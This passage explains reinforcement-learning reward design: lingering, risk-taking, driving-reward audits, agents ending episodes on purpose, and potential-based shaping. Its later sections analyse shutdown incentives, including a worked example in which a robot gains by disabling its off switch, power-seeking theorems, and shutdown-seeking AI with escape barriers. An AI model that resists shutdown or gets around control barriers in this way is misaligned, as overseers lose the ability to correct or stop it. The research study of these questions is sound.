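which gives V of about 50, half the true value. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the estimate is about 91.

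The remedy is to keep bootstrapping at timeouts and set the future value to zero only at true endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that this significantly improved results in simulated walking and running, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which often reached the time limit. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at timeouts raised walking robots' total reward by about 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground, although the robots could learn to walk without it.

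However, this remedy also stops the time limit from discouraging lingering, because the corrected algorithm values a bonus as if the agent could collect it forever. In the example with a limit of 100 steps, the agent chooses a goal worth 1 over any bonus below about 0.02 per step under the uncorrected algorithm, but only over bonuses below 0.01 under the corrected one. A bonus of 0.015 could therefore seem harmless until someone fixes the error. If the limit is part of the task itself, the algorithm should treat it as an ending, and the agent needs to know how much time is left.

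### A step cost trades lingering for haste

A penalty on every step can remove the incentive to linger. If each step gives a reward of r, a penalty larger than r makes the agent lose reward by waiting. In the grid with two exits, though, the penalty must fall within a narrow range. The robot never leaves when the net reward per step is positive, and it starts taking risks when that reward falls below −0.0221.

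Stopping a reward loop takes a higher step penalty, one that exceeds the loop's average reward per step, and that penalty then applies to every other step the agent takes. Klassen's bicycle already lost 1 per move but still gained by going back and forth, because each two-move round trip earned a bonus of 3. The penalty would have had to exceed 1.5 per move to stop it.

Sometimes no step cost works. Suppose a robot gets 1 for reaching a door, with no discounting. On the way is a beacon that pays 0.05 each time the robot rolls onto its square. From the beacon, the robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a short cut of 8 steps past an open stairwell. On the short cut, it has a one-in-ten chance of falling in at the last step, which ends the episode with no reward for the door. With a step cost of c, the expected returns from the beacon are

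safe route: 1 − 20c

short cut: 0.9 − 8c.

The short cut is better than the safe route when 12c is more than 0.1, so when c is above about 0.0083. But rolling off the beacon and back earns 0.05 for two steps, so the robot gains by repeating this forever if c is below 0.025. When c is above 0.025, the robot takes the short cut and risks the stairwell. At c = 0.03, for example, the short cut is worth 0.66 and the safe route 0.40.

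If the beacon's reward were reduced to 0.01, only step penalties between 0.005 and 0.0083 would work. Giving the reward only once removes the loop without any step penalty. The designer can then add any penalty below 0.0083 to encourage speed, and the safe route will still be the best.

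## Risk-taking: when step costs or weak penalties make danger worthwhile

In the grid with two exits, a robot that loses enough reward per step takes the shortcut past the bad exit. The same reasoning applies to any task with a safe route and a faster, more dangerous one.

### When a short cut pays

Suppose both routes lead to a goal worth G, and every step costs c. The safe route takes N steps. The short cut saves k of them but ends in disaster with probability q, and a disaster gives −B instead of G. Without discounting, the expected returns are

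safe route: G − cN

short cut: (1 − q)G − qB − c(N − k).

The short cut has the higher return when

ck > q(G + B).

The left side is the value of the saved time. The right side includes G as well as B because a robot that meets with disaster also misses the goal. With G = B = 1, q = 0.1 and four steps saved, the short cut is worthwhile when 4c > 0.2, or c > 0.05.

The threshold falls as the detour gets longer. If the short cut saves 20 steps instead of four, a step cost just above 0.01 is enough to make the danger worthwhile. If a designer tunes the step cost in a small room, the same reward function may therefore lead a robot to take dangerous short cuts in a large building.

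The threshold also falls if the disaster doesn't end the episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a target among pillars. A constant step cost penalizes long detours. Each step the arm's tip spends inside a pillar incurs a penalty of 0.2, but the tip can pass through and still reach the target. When an agent can still reach the goal after a collision, G drops out of the right side and the condition becomes ck > qB. In the example with four steps saved, this halves the threshold to 0.025.

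Discounting makes an agent hurry even without a step cost. If any disaster comes at the end of the short cut, the short cut has the higher expected return when γᵏG < (1 − q)G − qB. For G = B = 1 and q = 0.1, γᵏ must be below 0.8, which at γ = 0.99 requires saving at least 23 steps. Driving simulators often run at ten steps per second, so an agent rewarded only at the end would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster to save 2.3 seconds.

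*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a method for training simulated cars, gives no reward for arriving sooner because the discount factor already creates urgency. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) removes discounting altogether (γ = 1) to discourage hasty and risky driving. Its two test vehicles covered 17.3 km of a real track without human intervention. This shows that training without discounting can work, but Steinecker and colleagues also changed several other parts of the method, so it doesn't show how much the discount factor mattered.

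### When the penalty is too small

With no step cost and no discounting, the short cut is never worth the risk. The agent may still accept a large risk if there is no safe route and its only alternative is to do nothing. Setting off is then worth (1 − q)G − qB and staying put is worth 0, so the agent should set off whenever q, the chance of disaster, is below G/(G + B). With G = B = 1, it should accept any chance of disaster up to one half.

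If the agent takes risks to save time, the designer can lower the step cost or raise the penalty for disaster. If it takes risks because that penalty is too small, lowering the step cost won't help, and the designer has to raise the penalty relative to the reward for success.

The *indifference point* measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. Let S be the return for success, C the return for a crash and I the return for staying idle. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying idle:

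pS + (1 − p)C = I, so p = (I − C)/(S − C).

If staying idle gives 0, success +10 and a crash −20, the break-even probability of success is p = 20/30 = 2/3. The agent does better to go than to stay as long as it crashes on fewer than a third of its trips. The penalty is twice the reward, so one crash cancels only two successes. For the agent to stay put unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the penalty would have to be 99,990.

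### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test, as part of a longer checklist, to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. One of the ten tasks apparently allowed no collisions. For the other nine, they estimated the return of a successful trip, a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and staying parked.

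They calculated these returns from the formulas without running any trained cars. They assumed that the car earns the best available rewards for speed and progress and avoids needless penalties. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate the route's length, they assumed 1 km. They left out discounting, which they regard as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. The table names each reward function by its paper's first author.

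| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy 2017, CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang 2018, CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Jaritz 2018, racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Chen 2019, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min 2019, highway | 667 | 0 | 1,354 |
| Toromanoff 2020, city driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang 2020, city driving | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
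| Isele 2018, intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai 2019, LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Two rows correct arithmetic errors in the published sums. For LeTS-Drive, the formula gives −2,342 for a crash, not the published −515.71, and the published indifference point agrees with the corrected figure. The correction changes the highway figures by about 1% or less.

In seven of the nine, a car that crashes halfway scores higher than one that stays parked. All seven reward the car as it drives, for things such as speed or distance covered, and by the halfway point these rewards add up to more than the crash penalty. In CIRL, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle. Knox and colleagues also subtract 1,000 for a second spent in the opposite lane. Even so, a car that drives for two seconds and then crashes scores higher than a parked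 one.

The other two reward functions give no positive reward along the way, and both score a parked car above a crash. Their indifference points are still low. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.962, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if 3.8% of trips end in a crash. For Isele's intersections, p is 0.835, so the same is true with a crash on 17% of crossings.

The step cost adds to the risk at the intersections. A waiting car loses 0.01 per step, or 1 in total over the 20-second time limit. Where something blocks the car's view, Isele's time limit is 60 seconds, so a car that waits throughout loses 3. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, p falls to 0.65, which means that in these scenes crossing scores as well as waiting even if 35% of crossings end in a crash.

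Knox and colleagues converted these figures into distances to compare them with human driving. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in it. This comes to 1.02 km per crash for LeTS-Drive, where routes are about 40 metres long, and 0.11 km for the intersections.

They estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under all nine reward functions, driving at that crash rate scores at least as well as staying parked. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest, driving scores better even for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The comparison is rough, since the distances depend heavily on the assumed routes, and real-world safety standards don't apply to the racing game. But if LeTS-Drive had the same returns on a 1 km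 route, driving with a crash every 26 km would still score no worse than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all rewards in money as one way to set the penalties. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If arriving is worth $20 to a passenger, the penalty for a crash that kills one person would equal the reward for 580,000 successful trips.

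A trained car can have a low indifference point and still rarely crash. In all nine reward functions, success earns more than a crash, so a car that can avoid crashing without losing much reward should do so. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, gave simulated cars +1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for a collision, and let them keep driving after a collision. Without discounting, a car that collides once and then arrives earns 0.25 more than one that never moves. Yet after training, the average collision rate in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes was only 0.44%.

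But those scenes last only nine seconds, and the cars still crashed about once every 30 minutes. At 50 km/h, that is once every 25 km. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, which they treat as a demanding setting. Low indifference points matter most for a car that can't yet drive safely. Such a car should not set off, but under most of the audited reward functions it earns more reward by driving.

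### Driving rewards since the audit

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a later survey of driving rewards, found many of the same weaknesses. Designers often set the crash penalty by hand, and many give the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most add up the terms for safety, progress and comfort without giving safety priority. The review sorts rewards by type and does not calculate indifference points. It recommends combining a crash penalty that depends on severity with a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as a short time to collision, so that the agent also loses reward for near misses.

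Some recent reward functions still tolerate a lot of risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked is worth 0 and only these final rewards count, setting off breaks even at a success probability of 10/35 when the alternative is hitting a vehicle, and 15/40 when it is hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The car would still earn more on average by setting off than by staying parked if it hit a pedestrian on 60% of its trips and succeeded on the rest.

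The penalty is larger in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), where a collision subtracts 500 and reaching the goal adds 200. But the reward also penalises any difference from a target speed of 5, so a stationary car loses at least 5 per step, and waiting for 100 steps loses at least as much as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of this trade-off when an obstacle blocks the road and the car can either wait or drive into it.

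Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit but deliberately chose a small crash penalty. Their car earns up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point, so the main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route. Crashing halfway still earns 49 points, while staying parked earns 0, so this reward would fail the same test as the seven in the audit. The trained car had a vehicle-collision rate of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for an earlier agent, Roach, but it also trained on about 30 times as much data.

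A few designers now use a range of rewards instead of one. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw most of the reward weights at random for each simulated car and give them to the model as inputs, so that the cars drive differently. The reward for each waypoint is always 0.25, but the collision penalty varies, so some cars should accept more risk than others.

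### Large penalties and cars that won't start

Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small because a larger one would punish a beginner for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues also consider this objection to large penalties. If a car crashes with probability q and earns S for a trip without a crash, driving beats staying parked only when the crash penalty is below S(1 − q)/q. With S = 10, a beginner that crashes on 90% of its trips does better to stay parked if the penalty is above 1.1. Once it crashes on only 1% of trips, driving is better for any penalty below 990.

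Cornelisse and colleagues describe how penalties can teach a car to freeze during training. An untrained car hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal, so it mostly learns that actions such as accelerating lead to penalties. They recommend enough random exploration for the car to reach its goal a few times early on. Removing cars from the scene after a collision, instead of penalizing them, also avoids the problem.

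Rewards, as well as penalties, can lead an agent to stand still. Jaeger and colleagues found that when they trained with larger batches, the more elaborate reward used for Roach left the car motionless on many routes, because the car earned points just for being in the right position and facing the right way. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another reward with this risk, a survival bonus for every step without a collision.

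Knox and colleagues reply that the crash penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the car improves, so that the final reward function has the right tolerance for risk. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well.

Several projects have used rising penalties:

- In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a four-legged robot could learn to stand still because that avoided several penalties. The remedy was to multiply all penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1.
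- Steinecker and colleagues raised their penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2% of training, so that the car would not settle on staying still.
- *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road while reducing the reward for progress to zero. Both changes make a crash less attractive, since the car also earns less before it happens.

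Training in two stages can fail if agents learn a habit from the first reward that later training doesn't undo. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated pedestrians crossing in front of a car. They trained first with a simple penalty for speeding and later with a reward for saving energy. In the first stage they learned to dash across before the car arrived, and they then had trouble switching to a more efficient crossing. Rewarding energy efficiency from the start worked best in that scene, although the two-stage method helped in another.

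The penalty also has to rise only as the car gets better at driving, because if the car still crashes too often at the new level, it will again earn more reward by not driving. Knox and colleagues did not show that a car can learn well from a reward that passes their tests, and left that to later work.

### When danger is interesting

Rewards for novelty can attract an agent to danger even when the danger saves no time. Designers use them in games where other rewards are rare. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The other is trained on the screens the agent has seen and learns to predict those numbers. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives the error as a bonus.

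Burda and colleagues tested an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly obstacles and rewards hundreds of steps apart. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

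They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. A simpler novelty bonus, 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, shows how this could work. A corridor visited 10,000 times gives a bonus of 0.01, while a leap over a skull made only 100 times gives 0.1. If the agent often dies before the leap, the number of visits grows slowly and the bonus stays high. In one recorded episode, their bonus rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

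This agent also lost little by dying. Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue past "game over", because an agent that loses all future novelty by dying might be too cautious to explore. They cut off the return from the game's own points there, since otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again. But an agent that has collected every point it knows how to get has few points left to lose, so in the formula for indifference points, the crash is worth almost as much as playing safe.

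The evidence for this attraction to danger comes from watching the agent play, and Burda and colleagues' explanation is tentative. Removing the bonus would also lower the agent's score. It averaged 8,152 points with the bonus, compared with 2,497 for a standard agent without it and 4,753 for human players.

Later work has made novelty bonuses more effective. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) takes the network that Burda and colleagues kept fixed and trains it to tell similar states apart, which makes novelty easier to detect. Its agents completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which the earlier agents had done only occasionally. The bonus still depends on how unfamiliar a state is, so a dangerous state can earn as large a bonus as an equally unfamiliar useful one.

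## Self-destruction: when ending the episode is the best way to stop losing

A robot that loses reward at every step can stop the losses by ending the episode, either at the goal or somewhere else. In the grid with two exits, a large enough step penalty makes the robot give up on the goal and enter the −1 exit on purpose, because that exit is closer. A robot that takes a dangerous short cut also accepts a chance of harm, but it does so to reach the goal sooner.

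### When quitting pays

Suppose a goal worth G is n steps away and each step costs c. Right beside the robot is a harmful exit worth −B. If we ignore discounting and count the move into the exit as free, the returns are

going on: G − nc

quitting: −B.

Quitting has the higher return when

nc > G + B.

The left side is the total of the remaining step penalties, and the right side is the difference in reward between the good ending and the bad one. With G = B = 1 and n = 5, the robot should quit when 5c > 2, or c > 0.4. At c = 0.5, walking to the goal gives a total reward of −1.5, while quitting gives −1.

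Only future penalties count, so a robot that is nearly at the goal has little reason to quit. When the goal is far away, a much smaller penalty per step is enough to make quitting attractive. If the goal is 50 steps away, quitting becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.04 per step. That is the standard penalty in the small grid, where the robot behaves quite cautiously.

The threshold also falls when success is uncertain. If the robot reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends up in the harmful exit after the same n steps, it should quit when nc > p(G + B). In the five-step example, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when p is 0.5.

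An agent can also learn to quit when quitting is not the best policy. Early in training, a robot might wander for 200 steps before it finds a goal five steps away. At a penalty of c = 0.04 per step, the total penalty is 8 for wandering and 0.2 for going straight. Quitting is better than wandering, so the robot may settle on the exit before it discovers the direct route.

A large enough penalty for the exit removes the incentive to quit. If the time limit is T steps and the robot can always avoid the exit, the step penalties for going on add up to at most cT, so quitting can't improve the return when the exit penalty B is at least cT. For c = 0.04 and a limit of 100 steps, a penalty of 4 is enough. It is also enough without a time limit if γ = 0.99, because the discounted penalties of 0.04 per step then add up to at most 0.04/0.01 = 4.

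Researchers often call this behaviour suicide, meaning that the agent chooses an action that leads to a terminal state. The term doesn't imply that the agent suffers, wishes to die or has any concept of death. A Q-learning table produces the behaviour when its entry for the exit is −1 and its entry for the next step towards the goal is −1.5.

### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids death. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and that no computer could run, and AIμ, a version that already knows exactly how its environment works. At each step the agent acts and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. When the agent dies, it receives no more percepts and can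 take no more actions.

The mathematics represents death by letting the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. If an action can lead to two percepts, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the missing 0.1 is the probability of dying.

Martin and colleagues show that when an agent's probabilities for its next percept sum to less than one, the missing probability is equivalent to the chance of entering a permanent death state with zero reward. Their proof assigns the missing probability to a new "death percept" that has zero reward and repeats forever. A policy's value is the sum of discounted rewards over all possible futures, weighted by probability. Futures without the death percept keep their probabilities and rewards, and each death percept adds zero, so every policy's value stays the same. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even though nobody has given death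 a reward.

With a constant discount factor, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(e | a) [r(e) + γV(e)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, r(e) is the reward and V(e) is the value of what follows. If the action is certain to kill the agent, every probability P(e | a) is zero, so V(a) = 0 whatever the rewards are. Two theorems follow:

- **No reward is negative.** Assume that at least one action has a value other than zero. That value must be positive, so AIμ prefers that action to certain death.
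- **Every reward is negative.** Any action that the agent might survive has a value below zero. Certain death is worth zero, so AIμ chooses it whenever it is available.

The theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and they don't cover a mixture of positive and negative rewards. With a mixture, an agent that can die at once should do so when its best expected return from living is below zero, which is the quitting condition with B = 0.

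### Why shifting the rewards matters

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Adding one changes AIμ's behaviour because the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards shift. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.5 per step or die now.

| Change to the rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Best choice |
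|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Live |
| Subtract 1 from every reward while alive | −5 | 0 | Die |
| Also subtract 1 from the death state's reward | −5 | −10 | Live |

In the last row, the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward along with the others, so living is worth 5 more than dying, as it was at the start.

When AIXI doesn't know its environment, it has to learn the dangers from experience. But it only ever observes that it survived, so the world looks safer to it than it is. Suppose an agent initially gives equal odds to a safe world and a world with a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at only about 11%, even if that is the world it lives in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero on the path it actually follows. It may still expect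 to die from actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

They also caution that agents people can actually build may behave differently.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe how agents learn to kill themselves in the video game Road Runner. The player runs away from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. By dying at a precise moment on Level 1, the agent gets to repeat part of that level. It scores more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

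The agent dies here because replaying the easy level earns more points than playing the hard one badly. It loses a life but the game continues, so it isn't dying to avoid further losses. Saunders and colleagues say a human player would never get stuck in this way.

Researchers tried to prevent the agent's deaths on Level 1 by blocking fatal moves. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and replaced dangerous moves with safe ones, and a neural network then learned to imitate those decisions. In an early version, the agent found a way around the network after 16 million frames of play. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the network failed to block the fatal moves. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained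 the network. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any blocking.

In another experiment, the penalty for dying was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so dying could never be the better choice. Deaths became much rarer but didn't stop. This may be because of a problem seen in a similar experiment with the game Pong, where the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden outcome was and had to cause it again to relearn this.

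### Falling over to escape penalties

Walking robots can face the quitting condition in its original form. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a four-legged robot earns at most 1.5 points per second for following commands about its speed and direction. Other terms subtract points for faults such as bouncing, jerky movements and high motor torques. Moving up or down at 0.7 metres per second loses almost 2 points per second by itself. The episode ends if the robot's body hits the ground, and none of the nine reward terms directly penalises the crash.

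Suppose a robot that is still clumsy early in training loses a net 0.5 points per second. It takes 50 steps per second, so it loses 0.01 per step. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.99, staying up forever is worth −1, while falling over at once is worth about 0. The reward would therefore favour falling in this case, although the paper reports no deliberate falls.

One fix is to replace a step's total reward with zero whenever it is negative. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the documentation for a related training program, lists a setting for this, "only_positive_rewards", which is on by default. The robot then can't gain by falling, for the same reason that AIμ avoids death when no reward is negative. But totals of −3 and −0.1 both become zero, so a robot that improves from −3 to −0.1 gets no extra reward.

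Ending the episode at a fall can also discourage falling. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends the episode when the character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. This also keeps the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. The rule discourages falling only if the character would have earned positive rewards by staying up. If those rewards were negative, the rule would encourage it to fall.

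### Positive rewards and the off switch

Positive rewards give an agent an incentive to prevent anyone from ending the episode. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step, γ is 0.99 and its owner will switch it off after 50 steps. If the robot keeps working until then, its return is 0.1(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 = 3.95. If it first spends 20 steps without reward disabling the switch and then works forever, its return is 0.99²⁰ × 10 = 8.18, so it does best to disable the switch, although the designer never rewarded it for that. If the reward is −0.1 per step instead, both returns change sign, and the robot does best to press the switch immediately if it can, and otherwise to leave it alone.

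Curiosity can have a similar effect. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in games, even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about shutdown. It treats shutdown as a terminal state whose reward can be higher or lower than those of other states, rather than fixed at zero.

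Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state where it ends up matters. A designer can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best to stay on. With 1,000 such states and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,000 assignments.

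When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, they are counting the results of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. Whenever shutdown is the best state, swapping its reward with that of another permanent state makes that other state best. So shutdown can't be best in more arrangements than all the alternatives combined.

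The same argument applies to the video game Pac-Man. Dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other lasting outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

### What the count leaves out

The proof concerns optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. In a later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the theory to many suboptimal decision procedures.

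A further problem is that training may not produce an agent that maximises its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramár, who argue that agents with goals learned in training are also likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. It also notes Turner's own caution that trained policies do not optimise reward, and it treats whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as a cost as an open question.

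In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting. The paper's thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of count implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, designers could make agents harmless simply by offering them a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the same applies to ordinary shutdown.

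Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how it would act if they were rearranged. Suppose a kind person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values they give these outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

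A particular agent's behavior depends more on its actual rewards than on how many possible reward functions favor shutting down. A designer who gives a negative reward for every step and zero reward after the episode ends has chosen one of the less common reward functions under which shutting down early can yield a higher total reward.

An agent that avoids shutdown also need not take power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent might value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the assumptions behind shutdown resistance need more defence before they can support fears of human extinction.

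### Making shutdown attractive on purpose

An agent that seeks shutdown can be as much of a problem as one that resists it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence the press, even when they have to give something up to do so. The robot earning 0.1 per step, for example, is indifferent to the press only if shutdown is worth exactly 0.1/0.01 = 10. If shutdown is worth 9.9, the robot gains by staying on, and if it is worth 10.1, the robot gains by pressing the button itself.

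Some researchers therefore propose making shutdown attractive and controlling access to the button. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, because an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea for an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. The designers might lock the button in a safe and give the AI access once it has completed enough useful tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, without needing to use this skill against people.

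Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of being shut down is easier to specify than human flourishing, since a designer can simply reward the AI in training for pressing a button. They also expect less trouble after the AI succeeds. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to make sure it had made them, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

Conitzer makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work a secondary one. The AI runs inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get through it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. For instance, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet could then achieve its primary goal immediately by visiting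 the site.

The proposals face several objections:

- **Harmful exits.** The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way. Penalties for each step make this worse, because they also encourage haste. If the safe button takes k steps longer to reach than a destructive exit and each step costs c, the penalty for the destructive exit must exceed ck.
- **Manipulation.** The AI might deceive or threaten people so that they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this at length and consider it manageable.
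- **The wrong goal.** An AI rewarded for pressing a button might learn to value the press itself, and disconnect the button so that it can go on pressing. Conitzer suggests making the goal "press the button and thereby shut down".
- **Too little work.** *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that shuts down as soon as it can is fairly safe but not very useful. Even behind a barrier, it might spend its time looking for a way out. If shutdown is worth 1,000 more than carrying on and a step of work earns 1, another attempt pays whenever its chance of success is above one in 1,000. Conitzer recommends barriers that an AI either passes at once or never passes.
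- **Dependence.** People might come to rely on an AI for years before it finally finds the button.

Conitzer also sets out what it would take to prove that this method stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, four conditions would have to hold:

- Some lower level of ability is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
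- That AI presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion follows because the test in the middle always comes before the dangerous system and halts development. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The second assumption fails if ability jumps from harmless to dangerous, and the last fails if the developers switch the AI back on and make the button harder to reach.

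## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, and what still goes wrong

Lingering, haste and self-destruction can all arise because rewards meant as guidance also count towards the return. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to reward an agent at every step without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which measures how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra *shaping reward* of

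F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent usually gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving back. The theorem shows that a policy is optimal with this shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The theorem also shows that, apart from rescaling the task's own reward, no other form of added reward guarantees this for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

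Take the robot in the row of eleven squares, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of +1 for reaching the door on square 10. Let square n have a potential of n/10, and let the door, as a terminal state, have a potential of zero. A robot that rolls from square 7 to the door receives these shaping rewards:

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.02 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.01 |
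| 9 to the door | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

With discounting, they add up to 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −Φ(7).

Now suppose the robot turns back once and takes the path 7, 8, 7, 8, 9, door. The backward move gives 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.17, and the discounted total is

0.02 − 0.153 + 0.0162 + 0.0073 − 0.5905 = −0.7.

Shaping adds the same total reward on both paths. Reaching the door is worth 0.81 on the direct path and 0.656 on the longer one, so the direct path is better by 0.154 with or without shaping.

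The same cancellation happens on every path. For states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

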